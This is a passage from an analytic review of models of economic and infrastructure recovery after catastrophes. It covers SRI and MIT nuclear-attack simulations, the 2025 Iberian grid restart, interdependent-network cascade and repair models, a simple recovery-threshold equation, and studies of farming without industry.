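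Dresch knew what such models leave out, having written with a colleague named Ellis in 1966 that "no model or simulation, however vast" could capture the essence of American society. The 1973 report called its results upper limits on potential recovery, and they make more sense read that way. *The DYNEVAL (Dynamic Economic Values) Model* (Pugh, Nunenkamp and Krupp, 1981) describes a later model, built for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, that is explicitly of this kind. According to Hill, it balances supply and demand in every year and looks for the most efficient use of what survives. Such a calculation can show how fast a perfectly managed economy might recover, but it can't show whether a real economy would recover.

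### Refineries that reopen all at once

SRI also simulated an attack on oil refining. Total output, as a share of its level before the attack, was:

| Year after the attack | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23.7% |
| 2 | 21.8% |
| 3 | 61.4% |
| 4 | 70.6% |
| 5 | 93.7% |

The analysts assumed that replacing destroyed plant takes two years, so most of the lost refineries reopen together and output almost triples between the second year and the third. Another large rise follows two years later, and SRI's report attributed this two-year cycle largely to the assumed delay. If the analysts had assumed a four-year delay, the first jump would presumably have come two years later.

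The figures for the first two years are more informative. Output drops below a quarter of normal because the other sectors cannot work without fuel, so the model does represent a severe bottleneck, but it omits the difficulty of rebuilding refineries during a fuel shortage when the work itself takes a great deal of energy. SRI's report acknowledged that the model could not deal with transport bottlenecks and ignored institutional problems that might make the projected recovery rates impossible.

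These omissions were common at the time. Hill found that most input-output studies of nuclear attack reported favourable prospects for recovery, but they used coefficients that describe peacetime production and treated everything within a sector as interchangeable. Most also assumed that money, property rights and markets would keep working.

### Letting supply and demand come apart

*Civil Preparedness and Post-Attack U.S. Economic Recovery* (1979), a study for FEMA, surveyed earlier work and concluded that researchers had neglected most of the problems of managing a damaged economy, including finance, communications and people's behaviour. It recommended system dynamics, a method that simulates stocks, the flows that change them, and the decisions that control those flows. The method emphasises feedback, in which a change in one quantity eventually affects that same quantity, as when hungry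 workers produce less food and so become hungrier.

The study's second volume, by Gary Hill (not the reviewer) and Peter Gardiner, tested the idea on a small model of plant and equipment, intermediate products, labour and food. They simulated 24 months after an attack, varying such things as delays in communication, the time needed to find and retrain workers, and how far food shortages reduced productivity. They made little effort to measure these quantities exactly, because they mainly wanted to know whether a single model could produce both collapse and viability, in Winter's sense. The simulations showed that it could, but not how likely collapse is. Even when enough productive capacity survived, the outcome depended on policy and management.

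Pugh-Roberts Associates' *Development of a dynamic model to evaluate economic recovery* describes the much larger model that FEMA received in 1980. Its 13 sectors are households, government and 11 that produce goods and services. The MIT version also counts imports as a sector. The model recalculates its variables at least every three weeks.

When demand exceeds supply in the FEMA model, firms come under pressure to produce more, but they can do so only if they have workers, materials and transport. To expand, they must also expect demand to last and be able to finance the investment from cash or loans. In the dynamic inoperability model, by contrast, unfilled orders are enough to restore output.

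Like the pandemic model of Pichler and colleagues, the FEMA model stops production only when an essential input runs out. Shortages, technology and finance can change the input coefficients during a run.

Delays can then create new imbalances. The MIT group simulated an attack that injured many people instead of killing them. Total output was about a third lower in the first year, because the injured needed food and care but could not work. Managers in the medical sector ordered more hospitals and equipment. By the time these were ready, many of the patients had died, and the sector had excess capacity for over fifteen years while other sectors had shortages. In an equilibrium model with perfect foresight, managers would not have ordered the unnecessary hospitals.

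### Losing 8% of capacity and half of output

Sastry and colleagues first had to change how the model treated fuel. Its energy sector combined petroleum with coal, gas, electricity and water supply. Petroleum made up 30% of that sector's output, so losing all of it would have reduced every kind of energy by only 30% and left lorries with most of their fuel. They therefore "disconnected" about 95% of transport equipment after an attack on fuel. The vehicles still existed but could not run until the country had rebuilt refineries, developed other fuels or made vehicles that did not need petroleum.

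The simulated attack removed nearly all capacity to refine and import liquid fuels. It killed about 8% of the population directly and destroyed 8% of manufacturing capacity. Output fell by more than half in the first year, and almost 60% of the population had died within two years. Most of them starved because food grown in the middle of the country could not reach the cities on the coasts.

The main run assumed that transport capacity would match demand again after about a year, sooner than refineries recovered in SRI's model. It also left out psychological effects. Even so, output stayed at 35–45% of its pre-attack level until the simulation ended, 24 years after the attack.

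By then the original bottleneck was long gone. Nearly all the vehicles were usable again within about four years, but the economy needed only a third as much transport as before. Other shortages followed. In the metals sector, equipment wore out faster than firms replaced it, and about twelve years after the attack, capacity fell below what the economy was using. Stocks covered the gap for two years before metal use fell. Farming capacity fell short after about fifteen years. Food stores lasted several more years, and when they ran down there was a risk of a second famine.

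This sequence is the clearest difference between the two models. In SRI's refinery case, output rises sharply as soon as the missing plant returns. In the MIT run, people die and firms put off replacing equipment before transport is restored, so the economy does not return to its earlier state.

The group also changed one or two assumptions at a time:

| Change to the main run | Result |
|---|---|
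| Food imports doubled | Output about 15% higher |
| All imports doubled | Much the same as doubling food imports alone |
| All imports reduced | Output slightly lower |
| Transport restored faster | Higher output and faster recovery, but large swings |
| Transport restored more slowly | Little prospect of recovery |
| Mild loss of public confidence | Output about a quarter of normal for 20 years |
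| Moderate loss of public confidence | Complete collapse within three years |
| Slower transport and mild loss of confidence | Collapse, with workers withdrawing in the second decade |

Sastry and colleagues considered the last combination perhaps the most realistic. They use "collapse" to mean that the national economy no longer works as an integrated whole. They expected pockets of local or regional production to survive, so this kind of collapse may be recoverable.

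Another test spread the damage evenly across the economy, with an attack that killed 40% of the population and destroyed 40% of capital in every sector. Without psychological effects, output regained its old level in about 25 years. The direct damage was five times as large as in the fuel attack, but supply and demand had fallen together. When the group added a transport bottleneck lasting about a year and a half, output stayed at around a quarter of normal for the whole simulation. With a three-year bottleneck, it stayed at about a tenth.

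Imports mattered more in this test than in the fuel attack. The economy still recovered if imports started at zero and returned to normal over five years, but it collapsed if they took ten. The ten-year case is probably closer to what would happen in a global catastrophe, and even ten years could be too optimistic.

### How much depends on public confidence

The FEMA model includes a variable for public confidence, which measures how far people believe that work and investment will pay off. Its normal value is 1. It falls when living standards are below what people want or when output is shrinking, and low confidence reduces both productivity and the number of people willing to work. The MIT group compared two sets of assumptions:

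| | Mild | Moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in confidence if living standards are half of what people want | 20% | 50% |
| Fall in confidence if output is shrinking by 50% a year | 10% | 60% |
| Productivity if confidence is a quarter of normal | 60% of normal | 45% of normal |
| Participation in work if confidence is a quarter of normal | 75% of normal | 50% of normal |

At very low confidence, the total amount of work done (the product of the last two rows) is 45% of normal under the mild assumptions and about 23% under the moderate ones. Lower output then reduces confidence further. In the test with uniform 40% damage, the economy recovered almost as well with mild effects as with none, but with moderate effects output fell to zero within five years.

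Nobody has measured how confidence responds to a nuclear attack on this scale, so the sizes assumed for mild and moderate effects are both guesses. Pugh-Roberts drew on records of how people behaved in past disasters, and Sastry and colleagues left the effects out of their main runs because they were hard to quantify.

The consultancy's own simulations depended on the same guesses. Hill reports that after an attack destroying 10% of everything, output fell by 10% and then grew at its old rate. After 50% destruction, the economy stagnated at a third of what it could have produced, but when the modellers held confidence at its normal level, the economy grew at its old rate. They estimated that a downward spiral would begin somewhere between 25% and 50% destruction. An updated version of the model in 1984 also showed a spiral after 30% destruction, which its modellers attributed to the psychological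 response.

With evenly spread damage and normal confidence, the FEMA model recovers much as SRI's does, so abandoning equilibrium does not by itself make it collapse. The model can also fail without psychological effects, since the MIT group's main fuel run left them out and still stagnated. The guesses about confidence largely determine whether a depressed economy stays depressed or collapses.

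Finance can also prevent recovery in the model. In one run with confidence held constant, an attack destroyed half the country's physical resources but left firms' debts unchanged, and the economy grew for about three years and then declined. In a second run with the same physical losses, the government reduced debts in proportion to the lost assets, and the economy kept growing. A follow-up by Pugh-Roberts Associates found that the industries supplying natural resources could hold back the whole economy by falling out of balance with the rest. Hill reports that the most common obstacle in the follow-up's simulations was a shortage of cash for rebuilding.

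### Hungry people who stay in the cities

Sastry and colleagues describe their assumptions as uniformly optimistic, and many of them are. In their model, scarce resources go where they will help recovery most, financial records and communications survive, and radioactive fallout does no harm. Managers learn immediately what has been destroyed, and rebuilding the fuel and transport systems takes no investment away from other sectors.

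But the model also keeps the basic structure of the old economy, which could make its results too optimistic or too pessimistic. The MIT group worried that a fixed structure might hide the possibility of total collapse, but it could equally hide ways of adapting. In the simulated fuel attack, millions of people starve in cities while food remains in the farming regions, though real people would probably try to leave the cities.

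The group concedes this point. Survivors might move to Midwestern farmland and grow food by hand instead of with machinery and fuel, in which case "mass starvation would be avoided". Output would then settle at a much lower level than in the main run, and regaining the old level could take several decades. The model can represent this migration only indirectly, as workers dropping out of the economy because they have lost confidence. It therefore includes the loss of industrial labour but not the extra food the migrants might grow.

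The estimate of almost 60% dead therefore applies to a population that stays put and waits for deliveries. Sastry and colleagues do not calculate how many people could reach the farms without transport, or how many the farms could feed in the first year. Migration might save most of those who would otherwise die, or relatively few. It would also make output a poor measure of recovery, since a country that fed everyone by farming by hand would show less output on their graphs than one that kept its factories running while millions starved.

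*The Effects of Nuclear War* gave a more hopeful assessment of an attack on American oil refineries. OTA expected production to depend on a radically different economic system, but thought that most workers and equipment would survive unharmed and that the economy would eventually recover. This was a judgement, not a simulation result, so it is not strong evidence against the MIT results, but it allows for the change in structure that the MIT model rules out.

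### Neither model faced a real test

Pugh-Roberts Associates wrote that their model "can realistically simulate any degree or time sequence of nuclear attacks", because its equations remain consistent even under extreme conditions. This consistency stops a simulation from producing negative amounts of steel, but does not show that the equations describe how people would behave. The consultancy also compared the model with American data from 1965 to 1977, and its results were mostly within the target of 20%. But the economy mainly grew in those years and nothing like the simulated attacks happened, so the comparison did not test how well the model predicts recovery from an attack. SRI's model had no such test either.

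Germany after the Second World War is a rough check on the first stage of a collapse. Sastry and colleagues, drawing on Hirshleifer, report that industrial production was as low as 5% of normal between May and December 1945, although the war had destroyed only about 20% of industrial capacity. Transport had largely stopped. This supports their finding that output can fall much further than the physical damage suggests, but not two decades of stagnation, since West Germany recovered much sooner, though with outside help.

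The two groups also had different aims. SRI set out to produce plausible schedules for recovery, while the MIT group looked for the smallest attack that would bring down the economy and concentrated on the bottlenecks most likely to do so. Each found what it was looking for, so their headline results differ more than their models do.

Sastry and colleagues advise readers to trust the trends in their results rather than the exact levels. Beyond the first few years, even the trends depend on how firms, lenders and hungry people would respond to conditions that no modern country has experienced without outside help. OTA similarly wrote in *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) that "nobody knows how to estimate the likelihood" of industrial civilisation collapsing in the areas attacked.

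## Recovery thresholds: when damaged systems cannot repair themselves

Repairing one kind of infrastructure usually takes several others. Line crews need roads, fuel and telephones, and the companies that supply fuel and telephone service need electricity. In the dynamic inoperability model, this dependence never prevents recovery. If repair depends on what still works, however, a system may have a recovery threshold, a level of surviving capacity below which it decays faster than it can repair itself. A society below its threshold would keep declining even if nothing else went wrong. It could recover only with a restart inflow, capacity added from outside the failed system by an undamaged region or simpler technology.

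### Restarting the Iberian grid

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. High voltages made generators disconnect, which raised voltages further and disconnected more generators. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the collapse took less than 90 seconds and affected more than 50 million people. Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up the official investigation. The panel had 49 members, and its two leaders came from unaffected grid operators, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026).

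Most large power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and control systems run on it. After a total blackout, operators rely on "black-start" plants, which can start without an outside supply. In Spain these are hydroelectric. The Spanish government's *Informe no confidencial Comité de análisis 28A* describes how a restart works:

1. Operators create several electrical islands, small separate grids that each grow from a black-start plant or from a line to a neighbouring country.
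2. Once an island is stable, they add gas-fired power stations and customers a little at a time, so that generation and demand stay in balance.
3. When two islands are large and stable enough, operators join them, and they continue until they have reconnected everyone.

The main events of the restart, from the Spanish report and a chronology by ENTSO-E (2025), were:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:44 | First line from France live |
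| 13:04 | First line from Morocco live |
| 13:07 | First Spanish customers back, using 31 MW |
| 14:46 | Outside power secured for the equipment of all Spanish nuclear plants |
| 15:14 | First Spanish thermal generating unit connected |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black-start plants running, after failed attempts |
| 18:36 | First line from Spain to Portugal live |
| 22:30 | About half of Spanish demand restored |
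| 00:22 | Portuguese transmission grid restored |
| About 04:00 | Spanish transmission grid restored |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of Spanish demand restored |

The power stations' own equipment was therefore among the first to get power. Nuclear plants need electricity even when they are shut down, because their fuel still has to be cooled. Some ordinary customers also got power early, since a generator can't run steadily without demand to match its output. According to INESC TEC, a research institute, operators in Portugal reconnected customers in blocks of about 5 MW at first, then 10 and 30. Going faster risked swings in frequency and voltage that could shut an island down again, and some islands did collapse. REN, the Portuguese grid operator, announced in *Power outage across the Iberian Peninsula affects Portugal* (2025) that it was preparing to supply hospitals, security forces, airports, railways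 and roads first.

All this took more than 18 hours, even though hardly any replacement equipment had to be built. Most of the equipment was presumably intact because the generators had disconnected before they could be damaged.

### What the neighbours supplied

France's grid operator, RTE, re-energised a line to Spain within about ten minutes of the blackout. Its *Foire aux questions* (2025) says that RTE raised exports from 500 to 1,500 MW between 13:00 and 18:00, and to 2,000 MW after that. Even 2,000 MW was only 8% of the demand that Spain had lost, but the power came early and from a large, stable grid. Spain's grid restarted as three main islands, two from French lines and the third, in the south, from a Moroccan line that initially supplied 100 MW. When the Moroccan line tripped at 14:34, operators had to restart the southern island.

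The black-start plants were less reliable. The Spanish government found that several plants legally required to start on their own could not do so stably, and joined the restoration only after receiving power from another electrical island. According to Power Magazine, restarts from local plants failed in Galicia, Andalusia, the Levante and other areas, and operators had to re-energise those areas from neighbouring ones.

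Portugal is the best evidence of how a grid restarts without help from its neighbours. It had no outside supply for the first six hours, and one of its two black-start plants took more than three and a half hours to start, but both were running before power arrived from Spain. An isolated grid with undamaged equipment can therefore probably restart itself, though more slowly and with more failed attempts.

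The restart also depended on systems that the blackout had disabled. Distribution companies could not operate some of their substations remotely, even after power had returned, so they had to send crews. Control centres then had trouble reaching those crews because telecommunications were failing too. The investigators recommend that grid operators and important generators have at least 24 hours of voice communication that works without the public network. If a restart took longer than the backup batteries lasted, it would get harder as it went on, which could create a recovery threshold. The Iberian restart was quick enough to avoid this, so it doesn't show how long a restart can take before recovery is at risk.

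### Sudden collapse in coupled networks

Most early mathematical work on interdependent infrastructures studied how they fail. The best-known paper is *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010), by Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues. *Recovery of Interdependent Networks* (2016), by Di Muro, La Rocca and colleagues, describes its model as two networks of randomly linked nodes, in which every node also depends on one partner in the other network. Some nodes in the first network fail. Any node cut off from its network's largest connected cluster then fails too, as does the partner of every failed node. This can cut off more nodes in the second network, and failures pass back and forth until no more nodes fail or none are left.

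A small calculation shows how sudden the collapse can be. Suppose that nodes have four links on average. If a share *p* of the nodes in the first network survives the initial damage, the share *x* still working at the end satisfies

```
one network alone:      x = p (1 − e^(−4x))
two coupled networks:   x = p (1 − e^(−4x))²
```

The bracket is the probability that a node has a link to the working cluster. It is squared for coupled networks because a node and its partner both need such a link. The largest solutions are:

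| Nodes removed at the start | Still working, one network | Still working, two coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually as damage increases, while the coupled networks look fairly healthy until the damage passes about 38.6% and then fail completely. The earlier node losses would give an engineer little warning that another 1% would destroy the coupled networks.

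This result depends on each node having exactly one partner and failing as soon as the partner does. Real infrastructure often has spare connections and backup supplies. Clavijo Mesa and colleagues, for example, modelled a water treatment plant with five power lines. Danziger and Barabási (2022) report in *Recovery coupling in multilayer networks* that, after more than a decade of research, there is no convincing evidence that cascades in the power grid set off cascades in other infrastructures. Telephone networks and some railways fail without electricity, but their failure rarely causes a power failure.

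They reinterpret the standard example, the Italian blackout of September 2003, in this way. Overloaded transmission lines caused the outage. The loss of communications, which modellers often treat as part of the cascade, instead slowed the restoration of power. Communications played a similar role in the Iberian blackout. They failed because the grid had failed, and their loss then delayed the restart.

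### Repair in a race with the cascade

Di Muro and colleagues added repair to the 2010 model. After each round of failures, crews try to repair failed nodes next to the largest working cluster, and each attempt succeeds with probability *γ*. Crews attempt repairs only when both members of a pair are next to the working cluster in their own networks. The researchers reason that crews can bring equipment to the edge of a working network more easily, and that a node repaired in isolation would fail again at once.

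For any given initial damage, there is a critical value of *γ*. Above it, the crews win the race and both networks recover completely. Below it, both collapse completely. The model has no lasting state in between. The results divide into three ranges of damage:

| Initial damage | Result |
|---|---|
| Mild | The networks survive even without repair |
| Moderate | They recover if *γ* is above the critical value, and collapse otherwise |
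| Severe | They collapse even if every attempted repair succeeds |

In one type of network, where every node has five links, the moderate range extends to the loss of at least 60% of the nodes in the first network. Repair can therefore save networks from damage that would otherwise destroy them. The closer the system is to the critical point, the more rounds of failure and repair it goes through.

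Two assumptions limit how far the model applies to lasting collapse. The first is that repair starts in the first round of the cascade and keeps pace with it. But the Iberian grid collapsed before a repair crew could have set out. The model is more relevant to slow cascades, such as machines failing over months for lack of spare parts.

The model also assumes that repair crews work only next to the largest cluster. Once that cluster has disappeared, crews have nowhere to start, so this rule makes a complete collapse permanent. Grid operators, however, start isolated plants, build islands around them and join the islands later. The model has a real threshold for stopping a cascade, but it can't show whether people could restart the networks afterwards.

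*γ* also stays the same however bad the damage is. In the model, crews have fewer places to make repairs as the working cluster shrinks, but they don't lose fuel or telephones. Danziger and Barabási studied how losses of that kind affect repair.

### Flooded roads and slow repairs

To measure how quickly utilities repair damage, Danziger and Barabási wrote software that regularly copied the outage maps on American electricity companies' websites. During 2019 it recorded the location, start and end of more than 5 million outages. For most utilities, the number of repairs per hour was proportional to the number of current outages about 95% of the time. During the largest disruptions, such as a July 2019 windstorm that caused over 55,000 outages in the northern Midwest, repairs fell well short of that proportion.

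A limited number of crews and trucks could explain the shortfall without any dependence on other infrastructure. Danziger and Barabási tested this with Tropical Storm Imelda, which flooded roads around Houston in September 2019. A shortage of crews should slow repairs across the whole service area, while flooded roads should slow only the repairs near them.

Repairs were slow near the floods. After ten hours, crews had fixed more than 95% of outages over 30 km from a flooded road, but 40% of those within 5 km were still waiting. Far from the floods, crews worked as fast as they did without a storm. Near the floods, the number of repairs fell as outages rose. A shortage of crews would have made repairs level off instead.

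This is good evidence that damage to one infrastructure can slow the repair of another. The comparison is imperfect because places with flooded roads probably also had flooded substations and faults that were harder to repair. The effect also varied widely. Flooded roads caused only minor delays in central Houston but severe ones around Beaumont and in north-east Houston.

Danziger and Barabási call this dependence "recovery coupling" and represent it with a simple equation:

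```
repair rate = normal repair rate × [ 1 − α (1 − y) ]
```

Here *y* is the share of the supporting network still working near the fault, and *α* is the strength of the dependence, from 0 to 1. If half the local roads are open, crews work at half speed when *α* is 1 and at three-quarters speed when *α* is 0.5.

When *α* is 0, each network has a single steady state and returns to it after any amount of damage. When *α* is 1 and two networks support each other, there can be two steady states, one with most components working and one with none. The networks recover from small disturbances, but a large enough one pushes them into the failed state, where neither can supply what the other needs for repair. This is true even if the normal repair rate is high and damage is rare.

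A collapse lasts only if repair stops almost completely, which requires *α* to be very close to 1. Suppose the normal repair rate is 100 times the damage rate and *α* is 0.9. With both networks completely down, crews still work at a tenth of the normal rate, which is ten times the damage rate. At least ten elevenths of the components would then come back, so the failed state would not be permanent.

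Danziger and Barabási argue for an *α* of 1 because simulations with that value reproduce the shape of the shortfall in the outage data, while those with lower values do not. The Houston figures are less clear, since crews repaired 60% of the outages nearest the flooded roads within ten hours. But closing some roads is much less severe than losing all transport, and crews could also bring fuel, parts and helpers from undamaged places. The data include no grid that stayed down, so the permanent collapse is an extrapolation from the observed slowdown.

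### A simple model with a threshold

The following model reduces the problem to one quantity. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real economy. Let *u* be the share of capacity that works, from 0 to 1:

```
du/dt = r u² (1 − u) − d u
```

The first term is repair, at a rate *r*, and the last is loss from wear and accidents, at a rate *d*. The factor (1 − *u*) is the capacity waiting for repair. The factor *u*² represents repair jobs that need two things at once, such as power for the workshop and transport for the crew, each available in proportion to *u*. When half of everything works, repairs go at a quarter of the speed they would with full support.

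With *r* = 1 and *d* = 0.16, repairs and losses per unit of time are:

| Working capacity | Repaired | Lost | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 1.6% | Down |
| 20% | 3.2% | 3.2% | Balanced |
| 50% | 12.5% | 8.0% | Up |
| 80% | 12.8% | 12.8% | Balanced |
| 90% | 8.1% | 14.4% | Down |

The balance at 80% is stable, because repairs outpace losses just below it and fall behind just above it. The balance at 20% is the recovery threshold. A system at 21% climbs back to 80%, but one at 19% decays to zero.

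Setting repairs equal to losses and dividing by *u* gives *u*(1 − *u*) = *d*/*r*, which has the solutions

```
u = ½ ± ½ √(1 − 4d/r)
```

Only the ratio of losses to repairs matters for where the two balances lie. As it rises, they move towards each other:

| *d*/*r* | Normal working level | Recovery threshold | Share of working capacity a shock must destroy to cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
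| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 94% |
| 0.10 | 89% | 11% | 87% |
| 0.16 | 80% | 20% | 75% |
| 0.20 | 72% | 28% | 62% |
| 0.24 | 60% | 40% | 33% |

When *d*/*r* reaches 0.25, the two balance points meet at 50%. Above 0.25 there is no working balance point, so the system runs down from any starting point. A disaster can therefore both destroy capacity and make what is left harder to maintain. If it killed a third of the engineers and *r* fell by a third, *d*/*r* would go from 0.16 to 0.24. An economy that could previously have lost 74% of its working capacity and recovered might then fail after losing 34%. A continuing attack, as in some scenarios of collapse triggered by AI, would raise *d*.

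The threshold comes from the *u*² in the first term. If repair needed only one scarce thing, that term would be *r u*(1 − *u*), and any surviving remnant would grow as long as *r* exceeded *d*. At 1% of capacity, with the same numbers, repairs would be six times as large as losses. A threshold therefore requires repair to fall faster than capacity, not just to depend on the damaged system. In Danziger and Barabási's equations, repair falls faster because networks break into pieces, and working parts are of little use for repair unless they connect.

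Survivors can also slow the decline in repairs by giving the remaining electricity and fuel to repair crews first, as the Iberian operators gave early power to generating plants. Repairs then need not slow in proportion to total capacity. Such priorities would lower the threshold and might remove it, but they would leave less for everyone else, including the crews' own families, who still need food.

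Suppose equipment lasts 25 years on average, so *d* is 4% a year and *r* is 25%. One region starts at 19% of capacity and another at 21%. After 39 years, the first has fallen to 17% and the second has risen to between 23% and 24%. The first will decay to nothing and the second will recover, but surveyors could easily miss the difference a generation after the disaster.

### How much outside help removes the trap?

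Now add a constant restart inflow *s*:

```
du/dt = r u² (1 − u) − d u + s
```

With *r* = 1 and *d* = 0.16, losses exceed repairs by the most at about 9.3% capacity, where the gap is 0.70% of full capacity per unit of time. A system that starts from zero gets stuck unless the inflow *s* is larger than this gap. If *s* is 0.6%, for example, capacity rises to between 5% and 6% and stops.

The inflow needed is small compared with ordinary maintenance. At its normal level of 80%, the system replaces 12.8% of full capacity per unit of time, about 18 times as much. If equipment lasts 25 years, the critical inflow is 0.18% of full capacity a year. But an inflow only just above that works very slowly:

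| Inflow per year, as a share of full capacity | Result, starting from zero |
|---|---|
| 0.15% | Stuck below 6% |
| 0.20% | Half of capacity after about 420 years |
| 0.25% | Half of capacity after about 220 years |
| 0.50% | Half of capacity after about 85 years |

The inflow can stop once capacity has passed 20%, because the system can then repair itself. If the inflow stops earlier, capacity decays again. Inflow also can't replace a repair rate high enough to sustain the system on its own. If *d* were 0.3 instead of 0.16, an inflow of 0.7% would hold capacity at about 2.5%, and capacity would decay to zero whenever the inflow ended.

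A threshold therefore implies a permanent collapse only if the inflow stays too small forever. That is unlikely after a regional disaster. Spain had power from France within minutes, and Houston's crews could drive in from places with dry roads. After a global catastrophic infrastructure loss, few regions could help, so the inflow would have to come mainly from technology that works without the failed system, such as water wheels, draught animals and hand forges.

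Such technology counts as inflow only if it adds to the capacity that the model measures. A village smith can make ploughs indefinitely without electricity, but if *u* stands for the ability to make turbines and transformers, and nothing the smith makes helps to produce them, *u* stays at zero. If ploughs free enough people from farming to work in a foundry, and the foundry can make parts for a small generator, that chain is an inflow, even if it is slow. The equations don't determine whether survivors could build such a chain, so the value of *s* has to come from evidence about tools, materials and skills.

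## What a worldwide loss of industry would do to food, trade and finance

A country that loses its grid can usually buy transformers, fuel and food from countries that still have power. After a global catastrophic infrastructure loss, with electricity and industry down across much of the world, few countries would have any to sell. Nothing like this has ever happened, so researchers have modelled the effects on harvests, food trade and national income separately. Most of the models come from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a small non-profit, and some of them use each other's results, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

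*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) lists four possible causes of a worldwide loss of industry. The electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion could reach across a continent. A severe solar storm could damage large transformers, which are mostly built to order and take 12 to 24 months to produce. Coordinated cyberattacks could disable many grids at once. A pandemic far deadlier than COVID-19 could keep grid workers at home. In a scenario from *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (2021), short-staffed utilities fall behind on repairs until power stations shut down, and too few workers remain to restart them. Telephones, water and fuel extraction then fail, and so does the transport needed to deliver spare parts.

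None of these is likely to affect the whole world. Moersdorf and colleagues accept that a pulse would mainly affect the countries at war and their neighbours, and that solar storms are regional unless they are very strong. In *No Place to Hide?* (2026), a review of which regions would cope best with global catastrophes, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues report estimates of the harm from a severe storm that range from a manageable disruption to the loss of 10–15% of the world economy. Wide-area power failures happen about once a year somewhere in the world, and *What are cascading disasters?* (2019) notes that they usually take days or weeks to repair. The models below therefore describe a worst case, far outside anything grid operators have experienced.

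### Farming without fertiliser, pesticides and diesel

Moersdorf and colleagues divided the world's farmland into cells about 9 km across and compared yields of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which provide 57% of the calories people eat. For each crop they fitted an equation of the form

```
expected yield = exp( b0 + b1 × nitrogen + b2 × pesticides
                      + b3 × irrigated share + b4 × machinery
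                      + climate and soil terms )
```

They then replaced today's inputs with what farmers would have left:

| Input | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen fertiliser | About an eighth of normal, from surplus stocks | None |
| Pesticides | About a tenth of normal | None |
| Machinery | Normal, running on stored diesel | None |
| Manure | From working cattle only | From working cattle only |
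| Irrigation | Only where it needs no powered pumps | Only where it needs no powered pumps |

The predicted falls in yield were:

| Crop | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Yields fall most where farmers now use the most inputs. North America and Oceania lose about 30% in the first year and 48% later, and parts of Central Europe lose up to 75%. Africa loses about 26% in both periods.

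The first-year figures depend heavily on diesel. The world stores about 147 million tonnes of it above ground, and farms use about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year, so the stock would last them about 16 months if nobody else used any. If half went to lorries, generators and water pumps, farms would run out after eight months, which for some would be before the first harvest.

In later years, cattle pull the ploughs, with each animal working five hectares. At that rate, the world's 1.44 billion cattle could work more than four times the existing cropland. But few of them have pulled a plough, and farmers would need harnesses, tools and the skill to use them. Farmers would also have to keep the right animals alive through the first year, when Moersdorf and colleagues expect people to slaughter most livestock for food.

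Because the model compares different places today, it predicts that a farm losing its inputs will perform like one in a similar climate that already does without them. But farmers who already do without have suitable seeds, tools and experience, which a maize grower who buys new hybrid seed every year lacks. Seed saved from those hybrids may also do badly. The model leaves out seeds and skills because worldwide data are lacking, and Moersdorf and colleagues think most of the missing factors would make the losses worse. Earlier research, which assumed a return to pre-industrial yields, implied a fall of about 60%.

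However, the calculation exaggerates the losses because it compares predicted yields after the catastrophe with actual yields before it, and counts any apparent gain as zero. Suppose two farms of equal size grow 8 and 4 tonnes a hectare, and the model predicts 6 tonnes for both with their inputs unchanged. The calculation would record a loss of 2 tonnes a hectare on the first farm and no change on the second, which is a 17% loss overall without any catastrophe. The equations fit the data only moderately well, so this error could be substantial. Comparing predicted with actual yields also makes poor regions look safer than they are, since the model tends to overestimate yields on the lowest-yielding land.

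The estimated loss for rice is probably too small, because the fitted equation implies that rice yields rise by more than 10% without pesticides. Moersdorf and colleagues find this surprising and think it may come from poorly matched data.

The second phase also has no end, so yields stay at the same low level in every later year, even if someone restarts a fertiliser plant or the soil deteriorates. The model estimates the size of the harvest without industry, but not how long that condition would last.

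### Getting the harvest to people

The crop estimates do not allow for failures in transport, refrigeration or water supply. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that farmers still receive supplies and that food distribution continues to some extent. They leave out food preservation and consider water only for irrigation, although city-dwellers would run out of drinking water long before the next harvest. If the harvest fell to 55% of normal and a fifth of it then rotted or got stuck in transit, people would receive only 44% of a normal harvest.

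On the other hand, people could eat much of the maize and soybeans that now feed animals, so a 45% smaller harvest need not mean 45% less food. The world also typically holds four to seven months of food in stock, and six months' worth would cover a 45% shortfall for about 13 months. But the stocks would have to reach the people who were short of food, which did not happen in the fuel attack that Sastry and colleagues simulated.

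Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) model some of these links for the United States in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, connecting the grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport and the workforce to the food supply. They found that if the grid recovered from a cyberattack within weeks or months, food consumption would drop substantially, but there would probably still be enough calories for everyone if people shared them fairly. If recovery from an electromagnetic pulse took a year, there could be famine.

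This makes the length of the outage decisive, but each scenario assumes a recovery time, as the dynamic inoperability model does. Blouin and colleagues tested their model against the 2019 blackouts in Venezuela. This comparison is a useful check on how quickly food supplies suffer in a short outage, but a much weaker check on the effects of a year without power. The rest of the world was also working normally at the time.

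*Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) was more hopeful, concluding that non-industrial methods could produce enough food to feed everyone on Earth several times over. This is compatible with the famine result because Cole and colleagues estimated what people could produce with those methods, while Blouin and colleagues modelled an existing supply chain as it broke down. As with Winter's test of viability, having the physical capacity to feed everyone does not mean that everyone would eat.

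### When exporters have less to sell

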